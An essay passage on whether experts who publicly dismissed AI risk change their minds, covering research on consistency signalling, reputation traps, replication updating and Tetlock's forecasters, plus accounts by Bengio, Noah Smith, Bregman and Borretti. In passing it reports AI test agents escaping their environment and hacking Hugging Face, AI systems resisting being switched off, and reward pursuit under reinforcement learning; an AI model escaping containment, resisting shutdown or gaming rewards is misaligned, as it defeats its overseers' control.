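The example assumes that audiences treat consistency as a sign of ability and that experts know this. Falk and Zimmermann tested both assumptions in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017). They found that consistency is associated with skill, that other people value it, and that this leads people to act consistently. The figures below come from their 2011 working paper, which also reports the pea experiment.

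Participants looked at a page of 1,966 letters for a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They then did the same with a second page, knowing that it contained the same number of e's as the first but not that the number was 233. The experimenters paid for accuracy. Of the participants, 64 were also competing for a job. Another 32 people acted as employers, and each chose one of two candidates to make a third estimate, on which the employer's pay depended. Employers knew only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were. The chosen candidate received €10. A further 72 people made the two estimates with no employer involved.

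Three-quarters of the employers picked the more consistent candidate. Candidates whose estimates differed by no more than 5 had about a 70% chance of getting the job, compared with about 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31. The candidates evidently expected this, since their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 for the people without an employer.

Among people without an employer, those who gave similar answers twice were also more accurate, so it was sensible in principle for employers to prefer consistent candidates. But consistent candidates were no more accurate than the other candidates, presumably because the employers' preference had led poor estimators to make their answers match too.

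This is better evidence that an audience matters than the line-judging experiment, in which signing the paper had no additional effect. Falk and Zimmermann point out that neither cognitive dissonance nor a wish to save mental effort would predict a difference between the two groups. A private wish to be consistent can't explain the difference either, since both groups could have had it.

But the employers had very little information. They couldn't see the estimates themselves, and candidates couldn't explain why their second estimate differed from their first. The candidates also received no evidence against their first estimate, so they could repeat it without ignoring any. By contrast, a sceptic who changes her mind about AI risk can give her reasons, and her audience can judge them.

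### Newcomers and established experts

The reward for changing one's mind may depend on how long a person has been giving opinions. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, but eventually she becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change her investments when new information arrives.

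Li (2005) explains in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* that observers can't see how good the manager's information is, so they judge it by how much she changes her investments. Early on, when she has no past decisions of her own to disown, a big change suggests that she has learned something important. Later, it suggests that many of her past decisions were mistakes.

If AI experts behave like this manager, the established ones will respond too little to new evidence and the newcomers too much. On this model, the professor's problem could also have begun with the interview. If she was new to the subject in 2016 and wanted to seem well informed, she may have called the danger science fiction when she only thought it was improbable. She would then be defending a stance that had been too strong from the start. But Prendergast and Stole's result is theoretical and concerns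 investment, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is among scientists.

Li shows that a reversal can be a sign of ability if able experts' information improves faster than weak experts' information. Suppose the able and weak experts are the same as before, but nobody learns the truth for certain at the second stage. As an illustration, suppose the able experts' new information is right 95% of the time and the weak experts' is right 55% of the time. If an able expert's new information contradicts her first view, she should give that view only a 17% chance of being right. A weak expert in the same position should give his first view a 45% chance, so he has much less reason to abandon it.

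New information contradicts the first view of 23% of able experts and 50% of weak ones. If the able experts always reverse when this happens and the weak ones do so only a fifth of the time, about 70% of the people who reverse will be able. Weak experts in Li's model often stand firm even though they know that the truth will come out later. The highest pay goes to people who were right from the start, and a weak expert can only earn it by sticking to his first answer and hoping it is correct. Li expects audiences to value changes of mind most where decisions depend heavily on accurate advice, such as in wars and major economic reforms.

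### What audiences think of people who reverse

The clearest evidence that audiences penalize people for publicly changing their minds comes from politics. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) used scenarios in which politicians took either a moral or a pragmatic position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later changed their minds. Audiences tended to see the moral leaders as hypocritical rather than courageous, because they regarded a moral stance as a commitment that a leader shouldn't break. In a University of Utah account of the research, Kreps says that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring at first but look worse if they change their minds.

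These studies measure the penalty for reversing a *moral* position compared with reversing a pragmatic one, so they are weaker evidence about someone who got a forecast wrong. The philosopher Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, also objects that such studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. Even so, a sceptic who said that it was shameful to talk about extinction while AI was already harming people took a moral stance, and would probably look more hypocritical if she later joined in than one who had made only the factual claim that the probability of catastrophe was tiny.

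In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had repeated a well-known experiment on a large scale, failed to get the original result, adjusted the methods and failed again. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that the finding now looked wrong or that it was still real. Half of the participants imagined that the experiment was their own and predicted what other scientists would think of them, while the other half imagined that it was someone else's and said what they would think of that scientist.

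Their answers produced a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a worse reputation. The table shows the overall score and one of its components, which measured how suspicious people would be of the scientist's other work.

| What the scientist did | Overall, expected for oneself | Overall, given to someone else | Suspicion, expected for oneself | Suspicion, given to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
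| Admitted the error | 2.85 | 2.09 | 3.04 | 2.05 |
| Stood by the finding | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.86 | 2.27 |

The scientists expected to be judged much more harshly than they judged a colleague. They also thought better of a colleague who admitted the error than of one who didn't. When they imagined their own case, they feared the failed replication far more than the admission, which barely changed the overall score they expected. They seemed to mistake the direction of an admission's effect only when it came to suspicion of their other work, which they expected it to increase but which it slightly reduced. Fetterman and Sassenberg therefore have good evidence that scientists overestimate how much being wrong damages their reputation, but only a hint that they overestimate the damage from admitting it.

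Even the first result may be too encouraging. One group said what "other scientists" would think and the other said what "I" would think, and people may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. Most participants were psychologists, many of whom had found the survey through Twitter, and they may have been unusually keen on replication. The study also didn't compare junior scientists with senior ones, who may have more to lose or may be better able to withstand the loss. *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) reached a similar conclusion with a broader sample that included 4,786 American adults and 313 researchers. People judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replication evidence than by whether their original results were true.

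These findings fit the signalling example better than they might seem to, because the failed replication had already made the mistake public. Refusing to admit the mistake couldn't hide it and only made the scientist look stubborn or dishonest.

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied 84 entrepreneurs competing for business funding. The 20 who backed down when investors challenged their claims had nearly six times the odds of reaching the final as those who stood firm. Those who backed down may have been better candidates in other ways. In experiments, though, observers also saw people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent. On matters of opinion, however, people who backed down looked less intelligent.

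These results should be treated with some caution because one of the four authors is Francesca Gino. *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) completed a series of posts setting out evidence of fraud in four other papers that she co-authored. The reversal on matters of opinion does agree with experiments from the 1970s by Robert Cialdini and others, in which onlookers thought less of someone who quickly gave way in an argument, though the person who had won the argument thought more of whoever gave way.

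Scientists therefore probably fear changing their minds in public more than they need to when their peers can see that the evidence has turned against them. The fear may be justified for a leader who has moralised the issue, or for anyone whose audience thinks the question is a matter of opinion. AI risk arguments are about facts, but the facts are disputed and many listeners can't assess them, so a sceptic who reverses could meet all of these reactions at once. AI safety researchers might welcome her, as Cialdini's persuaders did, while readers who had trusted her for years might think she had caved in.

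### The reputation trap

Even people with no earlier statement to contradict can lose standing by taking a risk seriously. When the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn were planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, Price remarked that some of the issues they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation. They hoped Cambridge's good name would make the issues more respectable.

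Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls the problem a reputation trap. A subject becomes so disreputable that anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks becoming disreputable too. Scientists therefore avoid it, and those it has already discredited can't restore their reputations by argument because their colleagues have stopped listening to them.

Price's main example is cold fusion, the idea that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature. In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have seen signs of it. Many laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists concluded that the effect wasn't real. Price argues that the reasoning then became circular, with scientists ignoring new positive results because they "knew" from the failures in 1989 that cold fusion was pseudoscience.

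Much of Price's evidence is anecdotal. A US Navy scientist recalled that others had considered cold fusion "a career ender", and a physicist on a selection committee vetoed an article by Price that an editor had wanted for an anthology of science writing. The physicist may just have thought the article was wrong. The response to Google's funding of cold fusion research is stronger evidence. In 2019 the Google-funded team reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. The Navy group still said that this paper had prompted their own project, and the European Union described the Google work when it announced a grant of about €4 million for further research. Price argues that Google's name made it safer to work on the subject. But the team had also argued that nobody had yet tested the right conditions, which gave others a scientific reason to continue.

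Reputation traps save scientists a lot of time, since most fringe ideas are wrong. Price accepts this, but he objects to relying on them when wrongly dismissing an idea could be disastrous. A 5% chance that an idea is right may be too low for a scientist to believe it but far too high to ignore if the idea concerns a catastrophe. Critics of his articles mostly agreed with the principle but denied that cold fusion had anywhere near a 5% chance of being right.

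Cold fusion may be an awkward example for Price, because there may have been nothing worth rescuing from the reputation trap. He bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 three physicists ruled that neither had, though they were more open to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. Price replies that dismissing the field without considering the consequences of being wrong was reckless even if there turns out to be nothing in it, just as a reckless driver is at fault even if he hits nobody.

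### Telling the two costs apart

Suppose the professor and a colleague who has never said anything about AI risk both privately raise their estimates from 1% to 10%. If AI risk is still a disreputable subject in their department, either of them will lose some standing by speaking up. The professor will also have to explain the newspaper quotation, and only this added burden comes from her public stance. If both keep quiet, we can't blame her silence on the interview, because the reputation trap may be enough to explain it. If he speaks and she doesn't, the interview becomes a more plausible explanation, though two people could differ for many other reasons.

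The two costs can also change independently. If the subject becomes respectable, the colleague can discuss it freely, and continuing to dismiss it may even damage a person's standing. The professor will still have to explain her quotation, and it may embarrass her more because her audience is now more confident that she was wrong.

Price uses the term "epistemic slurs" for words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which express contempt for people as well as disagreement with their claims. If the professor used such words about AI risk in 2016, she made it a little more embarrassing for her colleague to take the subject seriously. She also made it harder for herself to do so, because she would now be joining people she had publicly called cranks.

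## Do experts cling to positions on which they have staked their names?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, showing new evidence to people who have publicly dismissed AI risk would do little good. Researchers have since measured how experts respond to contrary evidence, and the results are more mixed than Planck's remark suggests.

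### Psychologists and replications

Psychologists have recently repeated many of their field's well-known experiments on a large scale, and often failed to get the original results. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, used these projects to test whether psychologists changed their minds. The 1,096 participants, all graduate students or more senior, each read summaries of a few published experiments. In one, Americans had placed a rich resident further north than a poor one on a map of a fictional city, while people in Hong Kong had done the opposite. For each experiment, participants estimated the probability that the effect was real, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Twelve to 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave a new estimate, without being reminded of their first.

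He then used Bayes' rule to calculate where each person should have ended up if they trusted the replication.

| What the replication implied for the participant | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average according to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is less likely to be real | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| The effect is more likely to be real | 68% | 80% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. They made about 61% of the needed change when they should have lowered their estimates and about 41% when they should have raised them. Someone who went from 63% to 28% treated the evidence as about 4 times as likely without the effect as with it, when the model implied about 31 times.

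Part of this shortfall may be reasonable. The model treated each replication as a direct test of the original effect, but a psychologist might suspect that some unnoticed difference between the two experiments mattered. McDiarmid checked this by looking only at people who gave the replication the highest possible marks for quality and for similarity to the original. When these people should have lowered their estimates, they ended at 17% on average, closer to the model's 4% but still well above it.

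Another of his tests doesn't depend on the model. He randomly chose some participants to read the replication plan in advance and predict how various results would change their beliefs. If they had made excuses for unwelcome results, their beliefs should have shifted less than they predicted, but they shifted slightly more. Those who had believed most firmly in an effect did not become clearly more critical of the replication's methods after it failed. The journal version reports that participants' beliefs shifted about as much as they had predicted, and UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021) adds that it made no difference whether the results surprised them. Participants who considered themselves experts on motivated reasoning and confirmation bias did no better than the rest.

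#### Wanting a finding to be true

McDiarmid also tested whether personal investment made people harder to persuade. He had asked participants to rate their investment in each finding from 1 (a strong preference that later research refute it) to 5 (a strong preference that later research support it). When the evidence went against a finding, the people who most wanted it supported lowered their estimates *more* than the others did.

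This is partly because they had started higher and had further to fall. Among people who started with the same estimate, each extra point on the scale went with a final estimate about 2 percentage points higher. A psychologist who badly wanted the finding to be true would end up about 4 percentage points above a colleague who started equally confident but didn't care. McDiarmid's conclusion that investment had not made people resistant is fair for large effects, but this small difference is in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts, and it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

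His scale measured what people hoped, not what they stood to lose. He didn't ask whether they had written the original paper or defended it in public, and few of them can have had a reputation that depended on where people put the rich on an imaginary map. They also gave their answers to a research team, without an audience watching to see whether they would back down. The scale would work especially badly for AI risk, because almost everyone, including people who have never said anything about it, would prefer the evidence for a coming catastrophe to be wrong.

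A 2012 study by Panagiotou and Ioannidis, which McDiarmid cites, comes closer to measuring the effect of staking one's name. It examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, where those results disagreed. Scientists whose own studies had found a significant association were more likely than specialists in research methods to believe that a strong association existed. We would expect this if concern for their reputations biased them toward the findings they had published. But the comparison can't separate that bias from other explanations. The scientists also knew their own data in detail, and they may have run their studies because they already expected to find an association.

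#### Scientists who moved too far

Experts can also change their minds too much. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) studied scientists who were running replications themselves. The full study covered 214 scientists in six projects, each of which repeated the same experiment in many laboratories. The scientists stated how strongly they believed in the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing the other laboratories' results.

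These scientists overreacted to new results, whereas people clinging to their first opinions would have changed their beliefs too little. When a result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it, the scientists' belief in the effect fell sharply, and the size of the measured effect made little difference. To see why this is a mistake, suppose a laboratory has only enough participants to detect a real effect half the time. It would get a non-significant result 50% of the time if the effect were real and about 95% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.9 against the effect, so someone who had been 70% confident should drop to about 55%.

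One group of scientists reacted too weakly to replications and another too strongly, perhaps because scientists respond mainly to whether a replication succeeded and pay too little attention to how much data it included. They would then overreact to a small experiment and underreact to one with thousands of participants. Neither mistake has much to do with saving face. But the scientists in the six projects had put their names to a test of someone else's claim, so most of them probably had little to lose if the claim turned out to be false.

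### Political forecasters and their excuses

Experts on world politics have a worse record. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including professors, government officials and journalists. He reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that, on average, the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing. Their style of thinking affected their accuracy more than their politics did. Tetlock called them "hedgehogs" if they explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and criticised their own.

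He also tested whether experts learned from their mistakes. They estimated in advance how probable an outcome would be if their own view of the situation were right, and how probable it would be if a rival view were right. The likelihood ratio came from these estimates, so the experts were judged by their own standard. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, while foxes changed theirs by 59%. If an expert's own estimates implied that she should cut her confidence in her theory from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would cut it to about 74% and a typical fox to about 62%.

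When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs changed their estimates by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%. Foxes were equally cautious after failures, so they may have disliked changing their estimates at all. Hedgehogs changed theirs more after successes than after failures, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study didn't show this pattern. They had mostly leaned towards believing in the effects, yet they made more of the required change when the evidence went against them.

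Tetlock found that experts had seven ways to explain away a failed forecast. The examples in this table are for an imaginary expert who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would last another ten years.

| Explanation | What the expert might say about the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | The prediction assumed that the leadership would stay united, and it didn't. |
| An outside event intervened | Nobody could have foreseen the attempted coup of 1991. |
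| Almost right | Several republics were about to sign a new union treaty when the coup began. |
| Right, but at the wrong time | The country will come back together eventually. |
| Nobody can predict such things | Politics is too chaotic to forecast. |
| It was the right mistake to make | Overestimating a nuclear rival was safer than underestimating it. |
| Bad luck | The odds were good, but unlikely things sometimes happen. |

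Any of these explanations could be true. An expert who makes ten forecasts with 90% confidence should expect about one to fail, and bad luck would be the correct explanation. But experts showed their bias by using the explanations selectively. They claimed near misses for themselves but didn't allow their rivals to do the same. Tetlock also gave experts partial credit for forecasts they said were almost right. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when he made implausibly large allowances.

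The experts also tended to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. That would be harder for someone who had published the forecast in a newspaper, where anyone could look it up. A public stance might make an expert more honest about what she had predicted, even if it also made her less willing to admit she was wrong.

Fear of public embarrassment probably doesn't explain much of the hedgehogs' behaviour. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of the judgments were probably made off the top of the head, with no serious stakes and no public shaming for a mistake. Some of the experts may have defended the same theories in print and so still had something to protect. But if hedgehogs will explain away a forecast that hardly anyone knows they made, they can be stubborn without having taken a public stance.

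#### Famous experts

Experts with a higher public profile made somewhat worse forecasts. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstates the importance of fame by calling it the one consistent difference between better and worse experts. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the correlation between fame and worse forecasts as mild, and says that accuracy correlated more strongly with whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of Tetlock's book, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were also more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues.

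Overconfidence may have helped make some experts famous, so we can't conclude that fame made them overconfident. According to LeCompte, the media tend to seek out hedgehogs because they are more decisive and flamboyant. A journalist writing about AI in 2016 would have got a better quotation from someone who called the danger science fiction than from someone who put it at 1% and was unsure of that estimate. The findings about fame also concern accuracy and confidence, so they don't show that famous experts changed their minds less than others when their forecasts failed.

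### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify the small fields in which each scientist had worked, then compared what happened in those fields with what happened in similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

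After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. Both changes grew over time, and after five years the increase had offset the decline. Output by the scientists who had never worked with the star rose most among highly cited papers, with about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations and no increase among the least cited.

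Most of these papers came from people in other fields who had published little or nothing on the topic before, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers weren't necessarily young. They worked on the field's mainstream questions but brought newer ideas from elsewhere. Their total output didn't rise, so they seem to have switched from other topics rather than worked more.

Azoulay and colleagues say their results support Planck, but the results support only part of his remark. They show that a field can change when its leader dies, but not that the leader had refused to accept anything, because nobody measured what the leaders believed. The newcomers' papers also didn't generally overturn the field's earlier findings, so a leader could have accepted them without admitting a mistake. Azoulay and colleagues say that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established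 scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

The results suggest that a leading scientist's presence keeps newcomers out. Few of the stars had the power to do this deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The effect was larger in the fields of more accomplished stars. After the star's death, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 13% if the star's work had more citations than the median, and by about 4% if it had fewer, a rise that could easily be chance. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to put outsiders off. Newcomers also seemed less willing to enter where the star's former co-authors held influential positions, although the evidence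 for this is weaker.

If computer science works the same way, an eminent public sceptic could keep younger researchers away from AI risk even if she were willing to change her own mind. This would resemble Price's reputation trap, except that she wouldn't have to insult anyone. An increase in research on AI risk after she retired would therefore be poor evidence that she had been biased. But the life sciences consist of many small fields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that the pattern holds in sciences with a different structure.

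### Clear tests and long-range forecasts

The experts resisted most when they could argue about what the evidence meant. In a large replication, researchers choose the method before anyone knows the result, so psychologists who think the method is poor can say so in advance and have few excuses afterwards. The Soviet Union's collapse was as definite as a replication result, but experts could still argue about what it implied for their theories. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled how political advisers on the left and right had rationalised their failed predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He thought that politics gave them no corrective feedback.

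This comparison is rough, because the two groups had different professions and the researchers calculated the Bayesian benchmark in different ways. Ambiguous evidence also didn't make everyone stubborn. After a failed forecast, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount the benchmark required, almost the same share as the psychologists who read about a failed replication. Ambiguity seems to matter most for people already attached to one big idea, because it lets them keep that idea.

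The claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a long-range forecast, and it is harder to check than the forecasts Tetlock studied, because his experts lived to see most of the outcomes. People who say that AI could cause human extinction usually don't say by when. If nothing has happened by 2040, someone who publicly warned of extinction can say that the prediction was right but early. A public sceptic can likewise say that a worrying laboratory result came from an unfair test, and both could be correct. Tetlock has since co-written research on how people update their beliefs in debates about AI risk (Tetlock, 2025).

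Narrower claims, such as that no AI system would ever work around an attempt to switch it off, are more like the findings tested in replications. The evidence from psychology suggests that most experts who had made that claim would accept a clear result against it, though perhaps not fully. But they could still dispute what the result implies about a catastrophe. The professor might concede within a week that AI systems sometimes resist being switched off, and still argue years later that this doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

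## What have people who dismissed AI risk done as the evidence changed?

Several people who doubted AI risk have explained why they later changed their minds, and others have explained why they didn't. Many were responding to the same events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, four months later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development.

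These people describe what they believe changed their minds, but they may be mistaken. If Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, people whose reputations distorted their judgment wouldn't notice it and so couldn't report it. We also can't measure the bias from these cases, because nobody knows what any of these people would have thought if they had never spoken publicly. The cases still show what a reversal involves, and that people may keep the same view for many reasons other than this bias.

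### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio gives the most detailed account in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio began his research career in 1986 and became one of the leading figures in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was good for the world on balance, and kept working towards more capable systems, "somehow looking the other way".

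He says this was partly because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, so it seemed too early to design safety measures. Someone who accepted Russell's argument and held these beliefs could reasonably have left the problem for later, even with no reputation to protect.

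When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. They supported a position he had already taken in published papers, that AI systems still lacked some of the ingredients of deliberate reasoning. But that position was about what AI could do, not about whether it was dangerous. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well ChatGPT worked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

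The new timescale alone could explain much of Bengio's change of mind. Suppose someone in 2019 saw a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 1%. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the chance of human-level AI to 90%, the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 9%, even though the person's opinion of Russell's argument hadn't changed. These numbers are only an illustration, but someone could in this way ignore an argument for years and then suddenly act on it without ever having been biased. If Bengio's earlier papers made him slower to recognise what ChatGPT could do, they seem to have delayed him by weeks rather than years.

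Bengio says the change was difficult, mostly because accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work was doing harm. He writes that people want to see themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, and that human nature leads them to brush painful thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. These pressures don't depend on having taken a public stance, and a researcher who had worked in secret for decades could feel them too.

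Bengio mentions reputation later and more briefly, when he writes that scientists find it hard to admit a mistake, both to themselves and "in the eyes of others", but that science can't progress unless they do. He doesn't say whether admitting it to himself or to others was harder, and he doesn't mention ever having dismissed the danger in public. But he had publicly promoted AI's benefits, and in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that changing his mind wasn't easy because he had been a "huge proponent" of them. He therefore had something to explain to other people, but his earlier position was easier to amend than a statement that extinction was a ludicrous idea, because AI could be both very beneficial and very dangerous.

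His account is therefore better evidence of bias from self-image than of bias from a public stance. It also doesn't fit neatly into distortion, silence or avoidance. He read and understood Russell's book and wasn't hiding any alarm, but he didn't ask what the argument meant for his own work.

In the essay, Bengio's turning point is ChatGPT, but in the talk he said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. Both could be true if the new models made the danger seem near and his family made him care about it. Love for a grandchild isn't evidence about AI. It could lead Bengio to overestimate the risk, but it could just as easily lead him to underestimate it, since he would much rather believe that his grandchild is safe. He writes that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away.

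Bengio suspects that cognitive biases still affect him, and asks people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to examine why they are so certain. He advises researchers not to present themselves as staunch advocates of a single view, and compares overcommitment to a known problem in machine learning. Two models can fit past data equally well but make very different predictions about cases unlike any in that data, so someone who picks one model and ignores the other will be far too confident about those cases. The Bayesian remedy is to keep every view consistent with the facts and combine their predictions. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to be certain of doom or to ridicule other people's views as science fiction.

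### Writers who became more worried

In early 2023, the economics blogger Noah Smith published a post arguing that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not destroy the human race. In February 2026, he explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, why he had become much more worried about a catastrophe.

He originally argued that LLMs could only talk to people, so they could kill everyone only by persuading humanity to destroy itself, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching people such as bioterrorists how to do it. He now says he should have realised that computer code is also a language, so LLMs could learn to write software and eventually do so with little human help. He calls this "a big miss". He now also fears that AI will soon write the software that runs farm machinery, and could then cause mass starvation by shutting the machinery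 down.

Smith adds that he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", since a chatbot is only one way of using an LLM. That is correct, but it resembles the "almost right" defence that Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed. The narrower claim would have been true only because it left out the possibility that turned out to matter. Readers in 2023 wanted to know whether the technology was dangerous, and they couldn't have learned that from a statement about chatbots.

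Smith also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning publicly about AI risk, described a similar scenario in 2022, in which an AI system orders proteins by email and gets an unwitting person to mix them into something lethal. Both scenarios rely on a human to do the physical work, as Smith says. But Yudkowsky's AI system is carrying out its own plan, whereas Smith's bioterrorists already want to kill people and only need instructions. The main omission in Smith's 2023 argument was the possibility that an AI system might act on its own.

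These excuses didn't stop Smith from changing his mind, and calling the error small may even have made it easier to admit. He also kept some of his doubts. He thinks a robot takeover is still some way off because AI needs people to act for it in the physical world, and he expects that an AI system advanced enough to manage without people would see peaceful coexistence as the better option. He had made the second argument in a post only two months earlier. A person's public tone can change more than their beliefs do. When readers asked Smith why he now sounded so pessimistic, he said it was partly because his pet rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood.

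The historian Rutger Bregman had no well-known dismissal of AI risk to take back, because his reactions had mostly been private. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, a post from November, Bregman (2026) admits that for years he nodded along when critics called AI a con, and that he laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". When he met young researchers working on the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent.

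By the time Bregman confessed his old doubts in November, he had been publicly worried about AI for most of the year. *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast Ideas, features a BBC lecture in which he warned of existential risks from AI. In the middle of the year, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he accused his fellow progressives of denying what AI could do, much as many conservatives had denied climate change. He therefore had little to lose by confessing, and it may have helped him persuade people, since readers who share his old doubts might listen more readily to someone who once had them.

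Bregman says he changed his mind by comparing track records. He cites the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found that all but one were wrong. By contrast, he cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He also notes that OpenAI recently published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, which the critics he had trusted would have thought impossible.

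Checking forecasts is a good way to decide whom to trust, because a forecaster's record doesn't depend on how reasonable they sound. But Bregman compares one of the least accurate critics with one of the most accurate people warning about AI. The forecasts he describes are also about what AI can do and how many people will use it, and someone can predict those things correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's record still makes it harder to dismiss the danger on the grounds that capable AI is far away.

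In the mid-2026 essay, Bregman also accused AI sceptics of moving the goalposts. He said they first called AI a word-guessing program, then said that it couldn't reason, then that businesses weren't using it, and then that it was a financial bubble. Some sceptics may have retreated in this way. But different people could have made each claim, and the group would then appear to retreat even if nobody in it had changed position. To show that a particular sceptic moved the goalposts, we would need a series of statements by that person.

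Fernando Borretti, a programmer who used to be optimistic about AI, described a more gradual change. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he explains what he used to believe about each subject, why he believed it and what changed. For example, he had hoped that getting AI systems to behave as people intend would be a normal engineering problem, because early LLMs understood human morality well and their failures were small. He lost that hope after AI companies came to rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. He thinks this has made AI models harder to understand and more likely to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended.

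He also came to believe that people will willingly hand control to AI. He says no single insight convinced him, and describes "tiny little grains of evidence" that each pointed slightly in the same direction. If each grain had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, someone who started at 1% would need 26 independent grains to pass 50%. A public stance may do the most damage when evidence is this gradual, because anyone can find a sensible reason to ignore a single grain. A sceptic could ignore all 26 and stay at 1% without ever ignoring anything that seemed important.

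#### What a reversal costs a columnist

Reversing a public position may be easier for writers than for scientists. Smith's readers asked him to explain himself, and he wrote another post about it, whereas Bengio had to question the value of a research programme he had spent decades building. A columnist who covers many subjects can be wrong about one without losing much, and some audiences even admire writers for admitting mistakes. In *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*, from November 2026, Dalmia introduced the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on her podcast and said she most admired his willingness to rethink his core assumptions openly. Dalmia is a family friend, so others may be less generous.

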